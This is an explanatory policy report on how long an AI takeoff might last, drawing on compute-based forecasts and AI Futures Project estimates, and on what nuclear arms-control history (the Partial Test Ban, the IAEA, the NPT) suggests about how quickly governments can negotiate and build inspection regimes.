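# What governance of AI is feasible if the takeoff lasts five to ten years

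## Takeoff speed and how to time a government's response

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being able to do a modest share of human cognitive work to far exceeding people at nearly all of it. AI governance is the set of treaties, laws, technical standards, audits and hardware controls that governments, companies and international bodies use to try to steer that change. Parliaments would not have time to meet during a takeoff that lasted a weekend, but over fifty years they could respond roughly as they did to the car, by legislating after accidents had accumulated. An intermediate takeoff of five to ten years is harder to judge, because governments could build some institutions from nothing in that time but would still be drafting others when it ended. Working out which institutions could be ready requires knowing how long the takeoff would last and how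 long governments need to get from a warning to a working inspection. People measure both durations in inconsistent ways.

### What starts and ends the count

The usual terms for takeoff speed come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* how long it would take to go from a machine with human-level general intelligence to one radically smarter than people. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, this step takes minutes to days in a fast takeoff, months or years in a moderate one, and decades or centuries in a slow one. A takeoff of five to ten years is at the long end of "moderate". That category also includes takeoffs of eight months, which would pose a very different problem for a legislature than one of eight years.

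Behind Bostrom's speeds stands a ratio:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. If recalcitrance stays the same, twice the effort makes the system improve twice as fast. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because it would attract more money and attention. He expected effort to rise faster still after what he called crossover, the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Each gain would then speed up the next, which is known as recursive self-improvement. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

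The guide disputes the argument. Extra effort makes a project grow faster but need not bring it near crossover, and most tools help their own makers only a little. If Google made its search 10% faster, an employee who spends 0.5% of working hours searching would save 0.05% of those hours. AI companies now get much more help than that from their own tools. By June 2026, AI models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Writing code is only part of the work of improving a model, however.

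Others define the start and end of takeoff differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, start near human level but give two possible end points: AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. The second could come years after the first if hospitals and factories are slow to adopt AI. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

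These choices greatly affect how long a takeoff lasts. Suppose AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks in 2027, automates machine-learning engineering in 2030, reaches human level across the board in 2032, beats the best scientists in every field in 2033 and far exceeds everyone at nearly everything in 2035. Takeoff lasts five years by Davidson's definition and three by Bostrom's. It also lasts three by Gan's, but over a different period. "Takeoff" as used here runs from the first of these milestones to the last, so it lasts eight years.

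The classic definition of takeoff is the period from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, but Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both terms "very slippery". The estimates she cites for when AGI arrives range from two months before she wrote to ten years after. She prefers to measure AI's effect on the physical world, such as how many years of ordinary progress in batteries, materials or robotics happen in one calendar year.

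Economic measures can also make a slow takeoff look fast. Under a test proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which the research group AI Impacts lists alongside Bostrom's speeds, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. But AI could improve steadily for years while it remained a small part of the economy, and then suddenly come to dominate output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* works through this case, in which the takeoff is slow when measured by the technology but fast when measured by GDP. The same mismatch can arise if companies keep their gains inside the laboratory before they release anything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), singles out this possibility because outsiders would see so little of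 it. A finance ministry that watched only growth figures could notice only the last two years of an eight-year takeoff.

Starting the count early, at the modest share, avoids that mistake. It also means that the clock may already be running.

How much time governments have depends on both the length of the takeoff and its pace, which may be uneven. In Gan's model, which is an illustration and not a forecast, a full-speed takeoff takes 18 months, with the first half of the gain in capability taking 15 months and the second half three. If a seven-year takeoff had the same proportions, the first half of the gain would take five years and ten months, and an inspectorate that opened at the start of year seven would open when capability was rising fastest.

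### Too short to learn at leisure

Faster technological progress would be less of a problem if everything else sped up with it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people would not think ten times faster, and that many institutions run on rigid schedules. The effect would be the same as if technology kept its old pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

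Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) judge in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that well-considered international norms, policies and institutions typically take "years or decades" to conceive and put in place. They expect domestic regulation to go wrong either because legislators rush through a bad rule or because the technology makes a good one outdated.

Comparing "years or decades" with Bostrom's speeds shows why a takeoff of five to ten years is a special case. In a takeoff of days, only institutions that already exist are useful. In a takeoff of several decades, governments can try something, watch it fail and try again, which is how they have learned to regulate most things. If a new institution takes five years to set up, a ten-year takeoff allows at most two attempts, with the second ready just as the takeoff ends, and a five-year takeoff allows only one, which would come too late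 to be useful. For some takeoffs in that range, an institution would be worth starting if it took three years to set up but not if it took six.

A slower takeoff may help safety research in ways besides allowing more time for it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that researchers could see what kind of system they had to make safe, whereas those working earlier have to guess. Worry about AI would also spread through society, perhaps matching or exceeding concern about climate change, and they suggest that this could multiply the total amount of safety work by hundreds. That figure is a guess, but the mechanism is plausible, and it matters for governments too because worried voters can get legislators to act on a stalled bill.

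### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge gave the standard argument against simply legislating early. While a technology is young, governments can still change its course, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control becomes harder and slower partly because firms, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around the technology and so have reasons to defend it.

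*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that control usually lags behind a technology and then catches up. This record contradicts a strict reading of the dilemma, which would make regulation hopeless. Rich countries cleaned up their cars, though they began only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. It helped that the pollutants were familiar even where the engines were new. Civil aviation and nuclear power are safer than early critics feared because the danger is confined to a limited number of facilities or to highly standardized designs, and competent organisations can build several layers of protection around it.

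How far AI can follow these precedents is uncertain. A small number of companies train the most capable models, which resembles the nuclear case. But the article's list of risks that have proved hard to manage includes those with newly identified causes, those that depend on how people react to an innovation, and those that come from broad and weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI looks like all three. The pattern of lag and catch-up also works only if the damage can still be reversed when the response comes. A river can recover once the factory stops polluting it, but people disagree about whether a society could recover from a late response to AI.

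In a June 2026 essay, Amodei describes the dilemma as someone caught in it. He compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and politics to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He grants that legislation is often slow for good reasons, since governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily.

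Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024 closely matches Collingridge's early stage. Anthropic thought that future models might help someone build a biological weapon, but could not say what form the danger would take or how to test for it. The company had learned from its own voluntary safety rules that when requirements are written too early, 95% of the compliance work is likely to go to items that hardly matter, while some of the largest risks are left out. So it backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By mid-2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for mandatory third-party testing, with a government power to block a model's release. He also thought the steps policymakers were taking were at least a year behind the technology.

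Amodei sells AI, so he has a stake in his forecasts of its power. But the mismatch he describes depends only on Congress taking years to legislate, which few people in Washington would dispute. Governments also have tools other than legislation, and an agency that already has the power to act can do so within days. On June 12, the day after the essay appeared, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts.

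Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma and skip the remedies. These include keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that can be corrected later, and choosing systems that tolerate mistakes. Amodei similarly describes the early policies of safety advocates as measures that preserve options and prepare a fast reaction. But correction takes time as well as money, and a rule that takes four years to amend can barely be corrected during a five-year takeoff.

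### Five dates and three intervals

People often make true but useless claims about how long governments take, because they don't say what they are counting. In an invented example, marine biologists publish solid evidence that a new kind of trawl net strips the seabed bare. Governments ignore it for a decade, then open negotiations, agree on a ban, ratify it and send out inspectors. How long they took depends on which two of these five dates we measure between.

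| Event | What counts | Trawling treaty |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | Experts publish specific evidence of a harm | 2000 |
| Start of formal work | Governments open talks, or a legislature or standards body takes up the matter | 2010 |
| Adoption | The negotiators or legislators approve a final text | 2012 |
| Entry into force | The text begins to bind | 2014 |
| First real inspection or enforcement | Inspectors board a trawler | 2015 |

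A biologist who wrote the original paper will say that the treaty took fifteen years. Ten were waiting time, from the warning to the start of formal work; two were negotiating time, from then until adoption; and three were build time, from adoption to the first boarded ship. A diplomat who sat through the talks will say that it took two years, which is also right if only the negotiating time is counted.

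We record the date a rule enters into force but do not measure a separate interval for it, because that date is a poor guide to when the rule begins to work. A law can bind for years before anyone enforces it, and inspectors can sometimes start under a provisional arrangement before a treaty binds anybody. Enforcement starts when somebody inspects a site, refuses a licence or imposes a fine, and opening an office does not count.

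The lead time is the negotiating time plus the build time, here five years, and it starts once governments have decided to act. It is more reliable than the waiting time because it does not depend on which warning counts as the first credible one. Historians can disagree about that, and AI has had many warnings. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports one from September 2026, when Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to act. Lead times do make governments look better than they are, because a list of completed treaties leaves out the talks that collapsed.

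A response to a takeoff is feasible if governments can adopt it, build what it needs, and have it working while it can still make a difference. Governments could adopt many proposals that would start working too late. If each stage of an AI treaty took as long as it did for the trawling treaty, governments would open talks ten years after the takeoff began, which is three years after a seven-year takeoff would have ended. If they instead opened talks on the first day, inspectors would arrive at the end of year five, ten months before the halfway mark that Gan's proportions would give. If they opened talks one year later, inspectors would arrive two months after that mark.

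Some measures fail if they start two months late, while others still work. An inspector checking a dangerous training run has to be there before it starts, but a program to support people who lose their jobs to AI can begin after the first layoffs and still provide most of its benefit.

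## How long a takeoff might last

Nobody has seen a takeoff, so every estimate of its length comes from a model or a forecaster's judgement. Most of the models take how far AI has to improve between the beginning and the end of the takeoff and divide it by how fast AI improves. The main difficulty is that AI may speed up its own improvement along the way.

### Distance divided by speed

Davidson (2023) gives the fullest calculation of this kind in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. His takeoff runs from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, and he counts a task once firms could profitably rearrange their work around AI within a year. He measures the distance between these points in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. For example, an algorithm that reaches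 the same result with half the calculations doubles effective compute on the same chips. His best guess is that the AI at the end takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the AI at the start. This is four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, though he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible.

Developers can raise the effective compute of their largest training run by improving the algorithms, buying chips that do more per dollar, or spending more dollars. These gains multiply. Suppose that in one year algorithms become twice as efficient, chips do 30% more per dollar and the leading developer doubles its spending. Effective compute then grows 5.2 times, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude. The length of the takeoff follows by division:

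*length of takeoff = gap in effective compute ÷ average growth per year*

At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross. To cross it in five to ten years, growth has to average between 0.4 and 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. The size of the gap matters just as much, since at 0.5 a year a gap of one order of magnitude takes two years and a gap of eight takes sixteen.

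Growth of 0.8 orders of magnitude a year is a tight limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. That is about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. If that rate continued, better algorithms alone would close a four-order gap in ten years, and for the takeoff to last even five years, the computing power used in the largest training run could grow by a factor of no more than about 2.5 a year.

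Davidson did the division first with human effort alone and then added complications, which moved the answer a long way in both directions.

| What the calculation includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| The same, plus AI's own work on research and in the economy | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with uncertain inputs | 3 years |

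In the first two rows, people build better and better AI but use it only for demonstrations. Growth starts at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and falls to about 0.4 once the largest training run can't use a bigger share of the world's AI chips. Letting AI do useful work shortens the time from twelve years to five. The median across the runs is lower still, partly because full automation is easy to reach in some of them, which rules out a large gap, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a technical summary of the same model, gives a slightly different median of 3.6 years.

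A tenth of Davidson's runs finish in under ten months, and a tenth take more than twelve and a half years. Interpolating between his percentiles gives about a two-in-three chance that takeoff lasts less than five years and a little under a one-in-five chance that it lasts five to ten. His figures end when AI matches people at everything. He expects it to far exceed them within another year, so the full takeoff would be slightly longer.

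### When AI speeds up its own development

Whether feedback could shorten a takeoff to months depends mostly on what economists call the returns to research effort, or *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the researchers have already made the easier discoveries, so the next doubling needs more work.

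If *r* is exactly 1, the extra researchers and the extra difficulty cancel out and every doubling takes the same time. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, if the first doubling takes twelve months, the next two take nine and a half and seven and a half months when *r* is 1.5, or fourteen and seventeen months when *r* is 0.8.

The best estimates of *r* are above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. Both conditions are big assumptions.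 The estimates rest on limited historical data from research done by people, and *r* might differ once AI does the research.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI already improves AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They calculate that this would require each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model capability, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the figure since coding agents appeared is 9% and rising. So as of September 2026, AI was helping to improve AI, but progress still needed more people or chips to keep accelerating.

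### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in about a year. The group's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides this progression into stages.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire programming staff. To estimate when that will happen, the forecasters extended a trend, measured by the research organisation METR, in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. They adjusted it for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with its own development. In the second stage, AI acquires what they call research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. When it matches the best human at this too, it is a superhuman AI researcher, and the company's human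 researchers are obsolete. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then reaches superintelligence, which the forecasters define as being twice as far ahead of the best humans as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

The forecasters separate research taste from coding because a company with unlimited programmers would still have a limited number of chips to run experiments on. Past a certain point, faster coding only adds to the experiments waiting for chips, while better taste makes each experiment worth more. But with their median inputs, taste alone doesn't produce a runaway process, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in only 38% of the simulations, which is the main reason the model's takeoffs are usually slower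 than the one in *AI 2027*.

Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, then adjusted the results by judgement. He gave a 30% chance that the step from automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance of less than three years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview recorded earlier in 2026, he put his median at two years and his 80th percentile at about ten. Together, these figures imply only a 20% chance that the step would take between three and ten years.

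Lifland, however, starts counting when the automated coder arrives, which is later than the starting point used here. If AI could do a fifth of cognitive tasks in 2026 and the automated coder arrived in 2029, his median of two years would end in 2031, making the takeoff five years long by this report's definition.

The group revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would stretch to about a year and a half, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

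The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed the expected length of takeoff as well as the dates. It added the time a developer needs to train a new model before benefiting from a better algorithm, which lowered the chance of very fast takeoffs. But Halstead thought the takeoff model made slow takeoffs look too likely because it left out AI's help in designing and producing chips. He judged that including this help would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. He therefore gave each simulated takeoff, measured from automated coder to expert-level AI, an equal chance of a two-year limit, a five-year limit, a ten-year limit or no limit, so half of them could not last more than five years.

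In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of expert-level AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If we count the takeoff from 2025 and expert-level AI arrives at the end of 2027, superintelligence could not arrive before 2030 if the takeoff is to last five years.

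Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group has moved too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. They disagree by only a year or so, which gives little support to hopes for a ten-year takeoff.

Even a constant speed-up would shorten a takeoff. Doubling the pace in Davidson's simple eight-year calculation reduces it to four years. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, which would reduce the eight years to about six at the low end and less than three at the high end. These numbers are only illustrative, because one company's pace over a few months is weak evidence about a whole takeoff.

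The forecasters' record is another reason for caution. In December 2025 their new model pushed the median date for full coding automation back by three to five years. Eleven months later they brought their forecasts forward again by years. A government that planned around either forecast would have had to redo its plans within the year.

All the group's recent forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so someone who expects governments to step in can accept the forecasts and still expect a longer takeoff.

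### The case for a longer takeoff

Software can be copied in seconds, but a new chip factory or power station takes years to build. AI companies need chips to test their ideas as well as to train and run their models, and better ideas may not make up for a shortage. Chan and colleagues write that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion in progress if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. Tests on small models only sometimes reveal what will work on large ones.

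Algorithms might not keep improving at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year if the supply of chips stopped growing. Past algorithmic progress came while computing power was expanding rapidly, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, and may have depended on it. They add that electricity, capital or slow growth in the wider economy could limit the supply of compute. Both parts of the yearly growth figure would then fall together, and the takeoff could last longer than ten years.

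Training runs are another delay, since they can take three months or more. A takeoff of a few weeks is therefore hard to imagine, but one of two years is not, since it leaves room for eight generations of models with three-month training runs. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that there are possible ways around the delay. Chan and colleagues mention one, which is to keep improving an existing model after its main training.

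A shortage of data would slow some fields more than others. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have worked around this in mathematics and programming by letting a model make many attempts and learn from those that succeed, because a computer can check the answer at once. A biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow, and then the result may be ambiguous. AI could therefore far exceed people at mathematics and programming years before it did so at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, and the broad ones that matter to the economy. A takeoff ends only when AI far exceeds people at nearly everything, so its length would depend on the slowest fields.

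The best-known argument that AI's economic and social effects will take decades to arrive is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but spread at a pace set by people and organisations. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and argue that the later steps have their own speed limits. Factory owners got little out of electric motors for decades, until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. A hospital can't let AI make decisions about patients just because it passed an exam, and regulators, insurers and courts will want evidence that takes time to collect.

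Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals, but their argument is weaker inside an AI company, where the developer is also the customer and nobody needs a licence to try a new tool. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If adoption is as fast at its competitors, AI could pass experts at nearly everything while most organisations were still learning to use the previous year's models. The takeoff would then be short even though its effects took decades to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the takeoff as well only if AI had to learn a great deal from real use in hospitals, courts and factories that it can't learn in the laboratory, which is possible and, in some professions, likely.

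Critics of Davidson's framework argue that its structure fixes too much in advance. His code derives the difficulty of automating every kind of task from two numbers: the effective compute needed for full automation and the gap between that and the compute needed for 20% automation. If you make the last tasks a thousand times harder and leave the 20% requirement unchanged, the code makes the first tasks easier. Investors in the model then recognize AI's value about two and a half years sooner and invest heavily. There is no obvious reason to expect this in the real world. Removing the link between the first and last tasks lengthens the takeoff in this example from 8.6 years to 11.

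They also object that the model excludes some plausible kinds of slow takeoff. AI might automate the easy fifth of office work and then run short of good data for the rest, and disappointed investors would then cut their spending. That takeoff could last well over ten years even if full automation needed only a modest amount of compute. New kinds of work that AI couldn't yet do might also appear. Davidson himself lists as limitations that the model doesn't account for data or for delays in deployment.

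Since 2023, compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson expected, which suggests a shorter takeoff. The AI Futures Project reports that updating his model moves the typical date for full automation from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In his framework, the easier AI is to build, the smaller the gap it has to cross and the shorter the takeoff. The critics are right that the model can't rule out a long takeoff, but they have not shown that one is likely. For a long takeoff to happen, the bottlenecks they describe would have to start slowing progress soon.

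### Two routes to five to ten years

If nobody slows AI down on purpose, a takeoff of five to ten years has perhaps a one in five chance on Davidson's figures, and later evidence suggests the chance is lower. It would take that long because one of the bottlenecks proved severe. Chips might run short, small experiments might stop being informative, or AI might stall for years in subjects where it couldn't check its own answers. Governments would get the extra time without having to act, but they could not count on it, and would probably learn that they had it only after several years of slower progress.

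Governments or companies could instead slow the pace deliberately. Lifland and colleagues, who expect the fastest takeoff, call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and their group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes how such an agreement might work.

Suppose an agreement froze the computing power used in the largest training runs when the takeoff began, and the gap was four orders of magnitude. Algorithms improving at their historical rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year would close it in ten years. If AI made algorithmic research 1.7 times as fast throughout, closing the gap would take a little under six years, and at three times as fast, a little over three. The freeze would therefore secure five years only if AI no more than doubled the speed of that research. Limiting the chips available for experiments would help keep the speedup down, since the AI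 researchers would have less computing power to work with.

A deliberate slowdown also has to be in place before the fast part of the takeoff begins. Preparing one takes time, and AI keeps advancing at full speed until the slowdown takes effect.

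## Arms control: nuclear tests, nuclear inspection and chemical weapons

An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down would be a form of arms control, because each rival would give up something it values and want proof that the other had done the same. Governments have made several such agreements about nuclear and chemical weapons since the 1950s, at very different speeds. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators wrote a treaty on nuclear testing in ten days. Another, finished in 1996, has still not entered into force.

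Short negotiations can follow long preparation. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, compared ten arms control treaties and interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts. He found that officials usually work out definitions and ways to check compliance years or even decades before formal talks begin, then wait for a political opening. The 1963 treaty, negotiated in ten days, followed this pattern.

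### The Partial Test Ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe the fear of radioactive fallout that led to it. At the end of February 1954 the United States exploded a bomb about 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of one of them. In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a test ban, but only as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed every foreign military base, which the United States would not accept. Formal talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958.

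The talks had a promising start because scientists from both sides had spent that summer studying how to detect cheating. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Tests in the open air are easier to detect from abroad because the wind carries their debris across borders. An underground test may leave only a tremor, which can look like a small earthquake on a distant instrument, so inspectors have to visit the site to be sure.

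Negotiators spent most of the next five years arguing over who would carry out inspections and how often. The United States wanted 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet government offered three, withdrew the offer in November 1961 and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. By then it had walked out of the Geneva talks, after 353 meetings according to TIME's *World test ban chronology*. New American data had also slowed the talks by suggesting that tests and earthquakes were much harder to tell apart than the scientists had thought. The negotiators argued over those data for months before anyone learned that they were wrong.

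By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. The two sides were then only a few inspections apart, but the real obstacle was what inspectors might see. Khrushchev later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A government that is behind in AI would have the same reason to keep foreigners out of its data centres.

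The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both sides more eager for an agreement, but they argued about inspection for another eight months. On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, met him in Moscow on 15 July. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, Khrushchev refused to allow any inspection, and Harriman saw "obviously no use arguing". The negotiators turned to the limited ban and initialled a text on 25 July. The three governments signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

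Leaving out underground tests made this speed possible. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for on-site inspection, because each side could watch for the remaining kinds of test from outside the other's territory. Khrushchev was no more willing to admit inspectors on 25 July than he had been in 1961.

Having a proposal ready was not enough on its own, however. The United States had suggested a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet government had turned it down. By 1963 the two countries had set off more than 200 nuclear explosions in two years and come close to war. Harriman also thought that Khrushchev wanted a treaty to isolate China, which was about to test its own bomb. The negotiators needed only ten days because they were writing down a four-year-old idea that both sides now had reasons to accept.

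The treaty's narrow scope let underground tests continue for three more decades. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) recounts that Kennedy won the support of the US military chiefs by promising them aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it also removed the most visible part of the arms race, and with it much of the public pressure for a full ban.

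An AI treaty negotiated quickly on the same pattern would set limits on things outsiders can observe, such as the largest data centres, but not on research into better algorithms, so AI would keep advancing as algorithms improved.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Nuclear scientists called for international control of their technology as early as 1944, according to the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*. The first formal attempt, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected it. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency to the United Nations. It would spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy while helping to keep it from being used for weapons.

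Diplomats took only three years and seven months to turn Eisenhower's speech into an institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After talks with the Soviet Union, a working group of governments went through the draft statute in 18 sessions between February and April 1956 and adopted it unanimously, according to declassified papers at the National Security Archive. Eighty-two states then spent just over a month on the final text. *Atoms for Peace*, a law review article on the new agency, reports that seventy of them signed it on 26 October 1956. The IAEA came into existence in July 1957.

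The IAEA Bulletin (1987) reports that in 1959 the agency's safeguards division had five professionals and two secretaries, but no inspectors and no facilities to inspect. Safeguards are the agency's checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the staff were still working out what an inspection should prove and how. The agency's board approved the first rules in 1961. They covered only reactors of up to 100 thermal megawatts, a small fraction of the size of a modern power reactor. The first inspection took place in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

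Negotiating the agency therefore took two years and ten months, and building it took between five and six years. If governments proposed an AI agency on the first day of a ten-year takeoff and it kept to this schedule, its first inspector would arrive in the ninth year.

An AI agency might move faster, because the IAEA was delayed partly by a lack of things to inspect. The IAEA wrote its first rules mainly for equipment and material that it supplied itself, and in the late 1950s it had supplied very little. Large data centres already exist, so an AI inspectorate would have places to visit as soon as it had staff and rules. It would still have to decide what its inspectors should prove, and the IAEA took until 1961 to decide that for something as simple as a small reactor.

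### What the inspectors could see

Ireland proposed a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union put forward drafts in 1965, governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it entered into force in 1970. The treaty allows the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their weapons for the time being. All other members promise not to acquire any and must let the IAEA check their nuclear material. The agency had a model inspection agreement ready by 1972. Counting from the Irish proposal, the waiting time was seven years, the negotiating time three and the build time about four.

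Three years is quick for a treaty with such wide inspection duties, particularly since the same two superpowers had spent nearly five years failing to agree on a handful of inspections. Agreement was easier this time because the inspectors would be visiting other countries. Boudreaux and colleagues argue in a 2025 study of nuclear history's lessons for AI that the treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. The United States and China might likewise find it easier to agree on inspecting third countries than on inspecting each other, but most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries.

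What the inspectors were able to check grew slowly:

| From | Within the inspectors' reach | Out of their reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1961 | Reactors of up to 100 thermal megawatts that a government had placed under an agreement | Larger reactors and anything outside an agreement |
| 1972 | Nuclear material and activities that a member without nuclear weapons declared | In practice, anything it hid |
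| 1997 | More information and more locations, to help find hidden work | The same hidden work in states that refused the new powers |

The 1972 system could miss secret nuclear programmes, as became obvious in 1991. Iraq had signed a full inspection agreement but had built a secret programme alongside its declared one. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when a UN Security Council resolution gave them far greater access. The IAEA has acknowledged that until then it focused mainly on what governments chose to declare.

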